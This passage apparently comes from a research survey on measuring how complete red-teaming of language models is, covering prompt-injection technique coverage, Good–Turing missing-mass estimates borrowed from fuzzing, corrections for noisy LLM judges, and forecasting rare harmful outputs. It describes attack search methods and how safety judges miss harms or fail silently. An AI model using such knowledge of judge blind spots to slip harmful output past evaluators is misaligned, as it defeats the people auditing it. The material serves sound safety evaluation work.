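Nobody knows L or r for language. Shihab and Afrin put measured values into the formula as an illustration. The bound stayed at 0.48 until they had checked all 25 cells of their real archive, then dropped to 0.02. They stress that even the lower figure is not a guarantee, because two edits in the same cell can differ greatly.

#### When a fuller archive means a smaller problem

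Their tests on real judges show that the number of cells with successes is a poor measure of severity. Against one judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found successes in 10 of 25 cells, and the largest rise in score was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a second judge, from the RLHFlow project, it found successes in all 25 cells, but the largest rise was only 0.005. Anyone comparing the judges by cell coverage would conclude that the second was much weaker. If a success had required a rise of at least 0.01, the second judge's archive would have been empty.

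The ten cells also don't represent ten failure modes. The first judge scored a solution by averaging its step scores, and most of the successes came from adding plausible checking steps that scored above that average. For example, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises the score to 0.8, even if the conclusion is wrong. When the researchers used the lowest step score instead of the average, the number of successes fell from 44 to one.

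A third judge scored zero on everything because the software couldn't read its output. Shihab and Afrin excluded it. Had they kept it, it would have appeared to have no vulnerable cells. The same error can occur in red-teaming if a safety judge fails silently and the report counts missing verdicts as "safe".

### Counting techniques beside successes

Every team that builds an archive draws its own grid, a weakness that a published taxonomy removes. Damianakis and Psounis argue that testers should report the attack success rate together with *technique coverage*, the share of a taxonomy's entries for which at least one attack worked. Their taxonomy sorts prompt injections by how an attacker constructs the planted text, regardless of its goal or where the target model reads it. The version they use has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

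Their best evidence that success rate and the number of distinct vulnerabilities found diverge comes from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A version that only exploited what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. Of three defences tested with ASPIRE, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

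Their other reason is the experiment described earlier, in which training the target model on attacks built from two templates did not make it any safer against an unseen family of attacks.

AutoPI, their attacker, writes one injection for each sub-technique in every scenario and then revises those that fail. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, it succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B with over 90% of the techniques, while no competing method exceeded 65%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant model they tested, it covered 25% to 400% more classes than three recent competing methods. With only six classes, that would mean AutoPI covered five and the others covered between one and four.

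AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches through the same taxonomy of techniques that the evaluation counts, and the other methods were not given that taxonomy. The extra techniques it finds are no less real, but its lead might be narrower with a different taxonomy, and Damianakis and Psounis have not run AutoPI with one.

Technique coverage also depends on the level of detail. A class counts as covered if a single sub-technique in it works once, so an attacker could reach all six classes with 6 of the 132 sub-techniques. Because one success is enough, technique coverage is as sensitive to false alarms as cell coverage is. AgentDojo limits that problem by using a program to check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Sorting injections into categories is harder, because existing ones typically combine several techniques (the median template in the researchers'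 collection spans two classes and three techniques) and the choice of a single category is partly arbitrary. AutoPI avoids this in its own attacks by using one sub-technique at a time, but an adversary has no reason to follow that restriction.

### Estimating what the search has not found

Cell and category coverage both need a list. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't, and it dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking Enigma codes. It estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next attempt reveals a failure mode not yet seen:

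missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of attempts and f₁ is the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once.

To see why this works, we can remove one attempt from the sample and treat it as the next one. It would reveal a new failure mode only if no other attempt had found that mode, meaning the mode appears exactly once in the full sample. If we do this for every attempt in turn, the share that would have revealed a new mode is f₁/n.

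The algebra is also short. Suppose each attempt reaches failure mode i with probability p_i. The mode remains unseen after n attempts with probability (1 − p_i)ⁿ, so

expected missing mass = Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)ⁿ

The mode appears exactly once with probability n·p_i·(1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by n gives

expected value of f₁/n = Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

The only difference is the exponent. On average, the estimate is exactly right for a search one attempt shorter, so it is slightly too high for the current search. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) shows that the average excess is at most 1/n. It also shows that the formula works if one counts only "interesting" items, so a red-teamer has to sort the failures into modes but can ignore the harmless answers.

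With 1,000 attempts and 12 failure modes seen once, the estimated missing mass is 1.2%, or about one new failure mode in every 83 further attempts. If 100 of the attempts were failures, about 12 in 100 further failures would reveal a new mode, so sample coverage, as defined in the first table, is about 88%. The estimate is rough because a count of 12 can easily vary by three or four through chance, and Bubeck and colleagues' high-probability bound would allow an error of more than eight percentage points here.

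#### Borrowing from ecology

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to *fuzzing*, a kind of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software to try to make it crash. When a fuzzer has found nothing for a week, testers can't tell from that how likely a crash still is. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* treats each input as a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the tested program as a species. In most of the experiments, a species was a path through the program's code.

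In one example, a fuzzer testing an image library had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated missing mass of 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Finding one more path would then take about 1.3 million more inputs on average.

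No input had crashed the library, so if Böhme had counted only crashes, f₁ and the estimate would both have been zero, which is absurdly overconfident. Counting paths helps because an unseen crash is also an unseen behaviour. The probability of finding any new behaviour is therefore an upper limit on the probability of finding a new crash. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, call the first the discovery probability and the second the residual risk.

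This argument transfers poorly to language models. A tester who found no harmful answers could sort the harmless ones into clusters and count those that appear only once. But a chatbot can keep producing new kinds of harmless answers almost forever, so the limit would probably be too high to be useful. The limit would also fail if the judge labelled a harmful answer harmless and the software put it in a familiar harmless cluster. Böhme states the same condition for programs, where the guarantee covers only errors that the analysis can detect.

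#### What false alarms and misses do to the estimate

Suppose the judge flags ten harmless answers that don't resemble one another, in addition to the 12 real failure modes seen once. Each is counted as another failure mode seen once, so the estimate rises from 1.2% to 2.2% and the search looks less complete than it is. False alarms in the archive had the opposite effect.

One-off false alarms are therefore fairly safe for a developer deciding whether to stop, but they don't go away with more testing. If the judge produces ten in every 1,000 attempts, the estimate can't fall much below 1% even after the search has found every real failure mode, so a developer who had decided to stop at 0.5% would never stop. Repeated false alarms of the same kind, such as flags on harmless answers about kitchen knives, form one false failure mode with many members, so they don't change f₁.

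False alarms from the judge tend to make the estimate of undiscovered harm too high, which errs on the side of caution. But the estimate can be far too low if the judge never flags a certain failure mode, because that mode adds nothing to f₁, the number of modes flagged exactly once, however often it occurs. Suppose the estimate is 1.2% and one attempt in 20 reaches such a mode. The probability that the next attempt produces a harm the tester doesn't know about is then about 6.2%. Running more attempts lowers the 1.2% but not the 5% that comes from the missed mode.

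The formula for the total number of failure modes is even more sensitive. Böhme uses an estimator from ecology called Chao1:

total ≈ modes found + f₁² ÷ (2·f₂)

where f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. Say the tester has found 40 modes, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The formula gives 12 undiscovered modes, and the search has found 77% of the total. Ten one-off false alarms change the estimate to 40 undiscovered modes and 55%, because f₁ is squared.

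Sorting failures into modes causes errors of its own. Software that splits one failure mode into several clusters tends to create extra modes seen once and raise the estimate, while software that merges different modes lowers it. Böhme mentions a study in which even taxonomic experts judged correctly only 60% of the time whether two pictures showed the same bumblebee species. There is no reason to expect grouping a chatbot's failures "by underlying reason" to be easier.

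### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The derivation assumed that p_i, the probability of reaching failure mode i, stays constant during the search. This is true for an attacker that samples from a fixed model with a fixed instruction, as in the half a million unguided questions of 2022, but not for most of the methods in this report, which change the attacker or its prompts in response to earlier results.

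The effect can go either way. Suppose an attacker finds 12 failure modes once each in 1,000 attempts, then sends 9,000 rewordings of a different, familiar one. The estimate falls from 1.2% to 0.12%. The lower figure may be a fair forecast of this attacker's chance of finding a new failure mode on its next attempt, but the drop reflects the attacker's habits, which an adversary who searches differently won't share. An attacker that avoids everything it has already found would instead see each failure mode only once. If all its attempts succeeded, f₁/n would stay at 100% until it found the last failure mode, then become meaningless because none would be left to find. For this reason, Böhme excludes programs that systematically try each path once.

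Fuzzers also adapt. AFL, the fuzzer in Böhme's experiments, keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small changes to it, so nearby behaviours become easier to reach. In the image-library example, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 after six hours, but the fuzzer then quickly found many more.

Böhme nevertheless reported good results in 2018. AFL ran ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four of the programs and within 48 hours for the other two. But the reference value was each run's own estimate at 100 hours, so the estimates were bound to approach it by the end of the run. The results for the XML library libxml2 provide a somewhat better check. At 100 hours the fuzzer had found 7,656 paths on average, an estimated 66% of the total,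 which implies a total of about 11,600. After 800 hours it had found 10,846.

Later work was more pessimistic. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The estimates are too low because the probability of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, but they are based mainly on the earlier period, when that probability was lower.

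#### Proposed corrections

Böhme and colleagues responded with two new classes of estimator that account for this bias. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues address the related problem of predicting how quickly a campaign will still be covering new code at a later time. They fit a regression model that allows for the change in probabilities.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, describe a simpler rule, which is to trust the estimate only once f₁ has fallen to the level of f₂. If all species are equally common, this happens when each has appeared about twice on average, and the number of undiscovered species is then about half of f₁. The hope is that by then the fuzzer has little left to learn from feedback, so its probabilities have stopped changing.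 This is still an open question. The paper is a registered report, which sets out a test before running it. Attanayake and colleagues plan to compare guided and random fuzzers and to use artificial programs in which they know how much code an input can reach.

The waiting rule looks unpromising for red-teaming with a learned judge. Some failure modes are probably much more common than others, and one-off false alarms keep adding to f₁, so the two counts might never become equal.

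Bubeck and colleagues suggest another way out, although they were working on power grids and not on language models. They keep several random generators fixed and adapt only the choice between them. Each generator has its own missing-mass estimate, and the algorithm next uses the generator with the highest estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty:

f₁ for that generator ÷ its number of draws + c·√(log t ÷ its number of draws)

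Here t is the total number of draws so far, c is a constant that the user sets, and an item counts towards f₁ only if no other generator has produced it. The allowance is larger for generators with few draws, so the algorithm doesn't abandon one after bad luck. The method provably discovers items at the best possible rate as the collections become very large, if the generators draw uniformly from equally large sets that share no interesting items. A red-teamer could apply the same idea to several attackers with fixed instructions. The search would still learn which attackers to use, but each attacker's p_i would stay constant.

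The most direct option is to reserve some attempts for an attacker that never adapts, as the previous section recommended for finding blind spots, and to calculate the estimate from those attempts alone. The result is valid only for that attacker. A failure that this attacker would reach once in a billion attempts adds almost nothing to the missing mass, even if a trained attacker could find it in an afternoon.

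### From attackers to users

A developer deciding on a release may care more about the next user than about an attacker's next attempt. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same f₁/n to reports from beta testers, people who try software before its general release. If each report is a random user's encounter with a defect, f₁/n estimates the probability that the next encounter involves an unreported defect. Unlike a simple count, this estimate weights defects by how many people they affect, so ten defects in an obscure menu may contribute less than one on the sign-in screen.

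The result is an upper bound only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, it compared with the true value as follows.

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Runs in which the estimate was at or above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

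With 25 or 50 encounters, the "upper bound" was too low nearly half the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and cite existing formulas for its margin of error. A developer would need to add that margin to the estimate before treating it as a limit.

The data also have to record every encounter with a defect, including repeats. Public bug lists are unsuitable because people rarely report a bug that is already listed, so almost every defect appears only once. Many collections of red-teaming results probably have the same problem, since researchers remove duplicates before publishing. If a collection has no duplicates, the estimated chance that the next failure found will be new is 100%, regardless of the target model.

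The estimate also applies only to the software as tested. A crash on the sign-in screen hides every defect behind it, and fixing the crash exposes those defects to everyone who signs in. The problem is harder for a language model, because further training can change the probability of every failure at once. An estimate made before safety training can't be reused for the model afterward.

### Validation

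To test all these estimates, researchers could train a language model to have, say, 50 known failures of different rarity, run several attackers against it, and compare the estimated missing mass with the true one. None of the studies in this section did that. Böhme used ordinary programs with an unknown number of paths, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used simulated defects, and Shihab and Afrin used a simulated grid with known severities. Their experiments therefore give no error rate for a missing-mass estimate on a language model, with or without a learned judge.

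Such a test would need some planted failures that the judge can't recognise. If the judge could detect all 50, the experiment would measure the effects of adaptive search and false alarms, but not the effect of missed failures, the one error the estimate can't account for.

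## Judging and counting rare harms

To account for missed failures, a tester has to know how often the judge misses them. Measuring this requires truly harmful outputs, and there are very few of these when the harm is rare. "Rare" can also mean several things, which cause different problems.

A harm may be *rare in use*, appearing in only a few outputs per million, in which case most flags will be false even from a good judge. It may instead be *rare in the judge's training data*, like abuse in a language with few speakers. Any speaker of the language would recognise the abuse at once, but the judge may miss much of it. Or it may be *hard to recognise without expertise*, like plausible medical advice that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction. Such advice could be fairly common, but ordinary labellers would often mark it safe, so the judge's measured error rates would be wrong. Detailed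 help with a biological weapon probably has all three properties.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than most of the judges described earlier. The table shows its results on 100,000 outputs at different base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision | Rate the judge reports |
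|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1.89% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.01% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, only about 8% of flags are correct. The reported rates in the last column also make progress hard to track, because if a developer makes the harm ten times rarer, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reported rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%.

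Social media companies have the same difficulty. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels a sample of the content. If r is its sensitivity, f its false-positive rate and θ the true prevalence, the relative error in the measured prevalence is approximately

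f/θ − (1 − r + f)

The first term grows without limit as θ shrinks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, and with 90% sensitivity the measured prevalence is 90% too high. Low sensitivity distorts the estimate less, since cutting it from 90% to 50% lowers the relative error by 40 percentage points at any prevalence. The two kinds of error cancel when θ = f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for this labeller. The measured prevalence is too high when the true prevalence is below that value and too low when it is above.

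Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the labeller mainly for a low false-positive rate. This suits a company tracking a trend, because a labeller that always misses half of the violations still shows whether they are rising or falling. It suits a red-teamer less well, because the missed half may include the worst failures. The false flags are also less wasteful than they sound, because specialists at Pinterest who review them usually find material close to what the policy forbids.

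### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work back from the share of outputs it flags, p, to the true rate. The earlier formula for the reported rate, with the false-positive rate written as one minus the *specificity*, is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

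θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction works well when the harm is common and the judge is accurate. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 22% of outputs. The corrected rate is 0.17 ÷ 0.85, or 20%. If the specificity is really 94% or 96%, the corrected rate shifts only slightly, to 19% or 21%.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the judge from the table flags 1.089% of outputs, and the correction gives 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, or exactly 0.1%. But if the tester estimates the false-positive rate as 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected rate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate, and these are so close that a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate even to within 0.1 percentage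 points takes about 38,000 human labels on harmless outputs.

A small denominator also magnifies errors in the numerator. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so those errors become five times larger.

#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs. The tester subtracts their rate from the judge's rate on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the whole set. For example, if the judge flags 110 outputs in a sample of 500 and people call 100 of them harmful, the judge's rate is two percentage points too high. If the judge flags 22% of the whole set, the estimate is 20%.

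An improved version, PPI++, lets the tester decide how much weight to give the judge:

θ = harmful share of the sample + λ × (share flagged in the whole set − share flagged in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The tester chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, with large samples and the same human labels, ordinary PPI is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with only 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots. The 90% confidence intervals were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to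 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals gave almost no information. In several of the comparisons, the intervals from the judge's uncorrected figures never contained the true value.

Chen and colleagues simulated base rates from 10% to 90%, so these results don't show that PPI helps with rare harms. Under their variance formulas, PPI looks less promising at a base rate of 0.1%. The next table applies the formulas to two invented cases, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. The common harm has a base rate of 20% and is measured with 500 human labels and the judge with 95% specificity. The rare harm has a base rate of 0.1% and is measured with 10,000 human labels and the judge with 99% specificity. Each entry is the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

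| Method | Common harm (20%) | Rare harm (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.5 | ±0.06 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.4 | ±0.22 |
| PPI | ±2.1 | ±0.20 |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 | ±0.06 |

For the common harm, the judge makes the estimate much more precise. For the rare one, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are more than three times less precise than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, which makes its margin only 4% narrower than that of the human labels alone. (The human sample contains about ten harmful outputs, so these margins are rough.)

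When human labels are scarce, another option is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, but restrict the judge's two rates to ranges that the human labels make likely. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. They report squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also sort the outputs by the judge's confidence.

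The ranges widen when there are fewer labels, but they mean little when there are almost no harmful examples. If the judge caught nine of ten labelled harmful outputs, the range for its sensitivity would be about 71% to 94%. With no harmful examples, it would be 12.5% to 87.5%. That range comes entirely from the method's starting assumption, and it excludes the possibility that the judge misses nearly all harmful outputs.

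### Error rates measured on ordinary data

All these corrections assume that the human labels come from the same kind of output as the judge's verdicts. To save money, a tester might measure the judge's error rates once, on ordinary conversations, and reuse them for everything else. For Rogan–Gladen, this is valid only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is truly harmful.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on exam questions with known correct answers. He measured J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers written by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those written by Gemma 3 12B. A newer judge, Gemma 4 31B, did better on both sets of answers, but the gap between them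 was larger, with a J of 0.53 for Qwen's and 0.18 for Gemma 3's.

J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one model's error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In his simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

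A search's outputs can differ from ordinary data much more than two models' exam answers differ from each other, because the search selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, and 10% of a search's outputs are truly harmful.

| Judge's actual error rates on the search's outputs | Share flagged | "Corrected" with the ordinary rates | True rate |
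|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sensitivity, 20% false positives | 23% | 24.7% | 10% |
| 5% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 1.4% | 0.4% | 10% |

In the first row, the search has found harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. In the second, most of the harm is of a kind the judge misses. The correction moves both figures further from the truth. PPI would fail in the same way if its human labels came from ordinary conversations.

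Pinterest avoids this problem by drawing the content for human checks from the same random sample that the language model labels. A red-teamer can do the same by saving every attempt and having people label a random selection. If the attacker keeps learning, the selection has to cover the whole period that the estimate describes, because the judge's error rates may change during that time.

### When the judge flags nothing

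A developer may run 10,000 outputs past a judge and get no flags. The usual guide to what this means is the *rule of three*. If the judge's sensitivity is s and the true rate is θ, the chance of no correct flags in n outputs is about e^(−n·s·θ). That chance falls to 5% when n·s·θ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

θ ≤ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If a perfect judge flags none of 10,000 outputs, the result rules out harm rates above 0.03%. If the judge catches only 20% of harmful outputs, the same result rules out only rates above 0.15%. A judge that can't detect the harm gives no bound, however many outputs it passes. False alarms don't invalidate the bound, since they only make it less likely that the judge flags nothing.

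*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed system in which this happened, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here because when p is zero, its numerator is specificity minus one, so the corrected rate is zero or negative.

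In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems (22%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. If a judge with this record passed 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs would be 0.14% at a sensitivity of 22% and about 0.5% at 6%, and a cautious tester would use the higher bound.

These were mostly ordinary service failures, such as unordered items appearing in the cart, so they are weak evidence about severe harms. The reasons for the misses were also unusual. The judge often noticed that something was wrong, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. None of these conversations counted as a failure, because the developers had never connected the final pass-or-fail check to the judge's assessment of quality. The rubric also had no category for most of the defects, since it covered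 only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and cart contents under tone of voice.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that a testing system can discard defects its judge detects than that judges can't detect them. A developer could have found the missing connection by running a few known failures through the system.

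The study also shows that careful readers can miss defects. Two annotators independently checked 80 conversations for defects. One found 15 and the other found 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations on which they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

### What it costs to measure sensitivity

The no-flags bound depends on the judge's sensitivity, which a tester can measure only on truly harmful outputs. To know a sensitivity s to within a margin d at 95% confidence requires about

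1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

true cases. For a margin of ten percentage points this is 96 when s is 50%, the worst case, and 35 when s is 90%. Since the tester doesn't know s beforehand, 96 is the safer target.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample needs about 96,000 labels to include 96 true cases. At thirty seconds a label and $20 an hour, the rates assumed earlier, the labeling takes 800 hours and costs $16,000. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes 80,000 hours and costs $1.6 million. Specialists would cost far more, and each new kind of harm needs its own 96 cases.

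Labelling only the flagged outputs takes much less work, but we can't find what the judge missed that way. Testing the judge on purpose-written harmful examples avoids the search for rare cases, but it measures sensitivity to those examples, which may be more blatant than a real target model's outputs. Better shortcuts sample real outputs unevenly.

#### Labelling the suspicious outputs more often

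In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the outputs into groups, labels a larger share of the suspicious ones, and then scales each group's result up to the group's full size. Suppose a million outputs include 1,000 harmful ones. A judge marks 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 800 of the harmful ones. The tester has money for 10,000 labels and uses 2,000 on the suspicious group and 8,000 on the rest.

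The suspicious group yields about 160 harmful outputs, whereas labeling 10,000 outputs at random would have yielded about 10. This makes the estimate of the overall rate roughly twice as precise. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the harmful outputs the judge missed. The 8,000 outputs labeled from the unsuspicious group include fewer than two harmful ones on average, and each one found represents about 124 in that group. The judge's true sensitivity is 80%. If the tester finds no harmful outputs among those 8,000, which happens 20% of the time, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. The estimate is 87% if the tester finds one and 68% if the tester finds three.

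*Importance sampling* replaces the groups with a separate probability for each output. If the tester selects output i with probability q_i, and y_i is 1 when people call it harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

θ = (sum of y_i/q_i) ÷ (sum of 1/q_i)

Dividing each result by its probability of being sampled stops the suspicious outputs from inflating the estimated rate. Pinterest samples content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score from another model. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The estimate is unbiased even if the risk score is inaccurate. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the average error stayed below 0.3%, although the confidence interval became 63% wider.

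Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, using the score in the ordinary way narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. When the score was raised to the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was nearly three times as wide as with ordinary use because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate.

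When the judge's own scores guide sampling, harms that the judge misses get a tiny probability of selection. Pinterest adds a small constant so that every item has some chance of selection, but a sample may still contain none of these harms, and the interval will then be too narrow. Testers should therefore use a score that doesn't come from the judge under test or a closely related model.

#### Sampling from a less safe model

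Uneven labelling can't help if the target model hasn't yet produced the harmful output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for random sampling, a problem it calls *low probability estimation*. It compares two approaches in small models. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal activations.

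*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the model's answers. The researchers alter the target model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that resembles it but produces harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and multiply each harmful answer by

probability under the target model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

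Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less probable under the target model. The target model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 1 in 100,000. A thousand samples from the unsafe version contain about 100 harmful answers, while a thousand from the target model would have a 1% chance of containing one.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the target model, but they create a series of mixtures of the two. They measure the failure rate in the mixtures where failures are common and extend the trend to the target model. By their own comparison, this takes 30 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling.

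These methods address only how rarely harmful answers appear in use. Somebody still has to recognise the harmful answers the unsafe version writes, and a judge with a blind spot would miss those too. But the methods make validation easier, because specialists would have a hundred real examples to label instead of none.

### Checking judges against specialists

Among these studies, Pinterest's validation most directly compares current models with specialist labels. Specialists decided the correct labels for a test set covering two policy areas. The table shows the results for one area as percentage-point differences from a single trained, non-specialist reviewer.

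| Labeller | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three model verdicts | −5.0 | −2.7 |

The models' sensitivities differed by up to 18 points on the same content. Two of the models raised fewer false alarms than the human reviewer but missed more violations. In the other policy area, the majority verdict of three models almost matched the reviewer on both measures.

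These figures also illustrate why a test set's error rates don't apply to a whole platform. The human reviewer's false-positive rate must have been at least 2.7%, since no such rate can be negative. If it were that high on ordinary content, at least 96% of the reviewer's flags would be false at a prevalence of 0.1%. The test set therefore probably contains far more borderline material than the platform as a whole.

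There is little evidence on how well judges recognise the harms that matter most. Dobi and colleagues don't name the policy areas or publish absolute error rates, so their results can't show how well judges recognise dangerous biological, chemical or cybersecurity content, or encouragement of self-harm. Chen and colleagues and Fiedler tested preferences and exam answers. The *AI Security Leaderboard* audit did cover biology, but its labellers had no expertise in the subject. The 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed came from a general dataset rather than a sample of rare, specialised harms.

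A convincing study would have specialists label a random sample of the outputs that judges pass as well as those they flag. At realistic base rates, this would take tens of thousands of expert labels unless the researchers used the sampling methods above. Without such a study, nobody can reliably estimate s in the no-flags bound for these harms.

### Forecasting failures at larger scale

A test of a thousand inputs may find no failures even though a billion inputs after release would produce some. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict those failures from the small test. They use the fact that a target model may rarely give a harmful answer to an input it usually answers safely. The chance that an input draws the harmful behaviour is its *elicitation probability*, which can be well above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared.

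The forecast relies on the riskiest inputs. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one input in n exceeds. The researchers convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and find that among the highest scores, the score of Q(n) is roughly linear in log n. They fit a line to the ten riskiest test inputs and extend it to larger n. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for many kinds of data.

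The line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

| Inputs | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who sampled each of 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, 100,000 inputs would include one on which the model fails 10% of the time.

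Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned base versions. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including some with as few as 100 inputs, this figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs.

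The method assumes inputs after release come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues simulated adversaries who don't adapt, so a search that learns from its results could find riskier inputs sooner than the forecast predicts.

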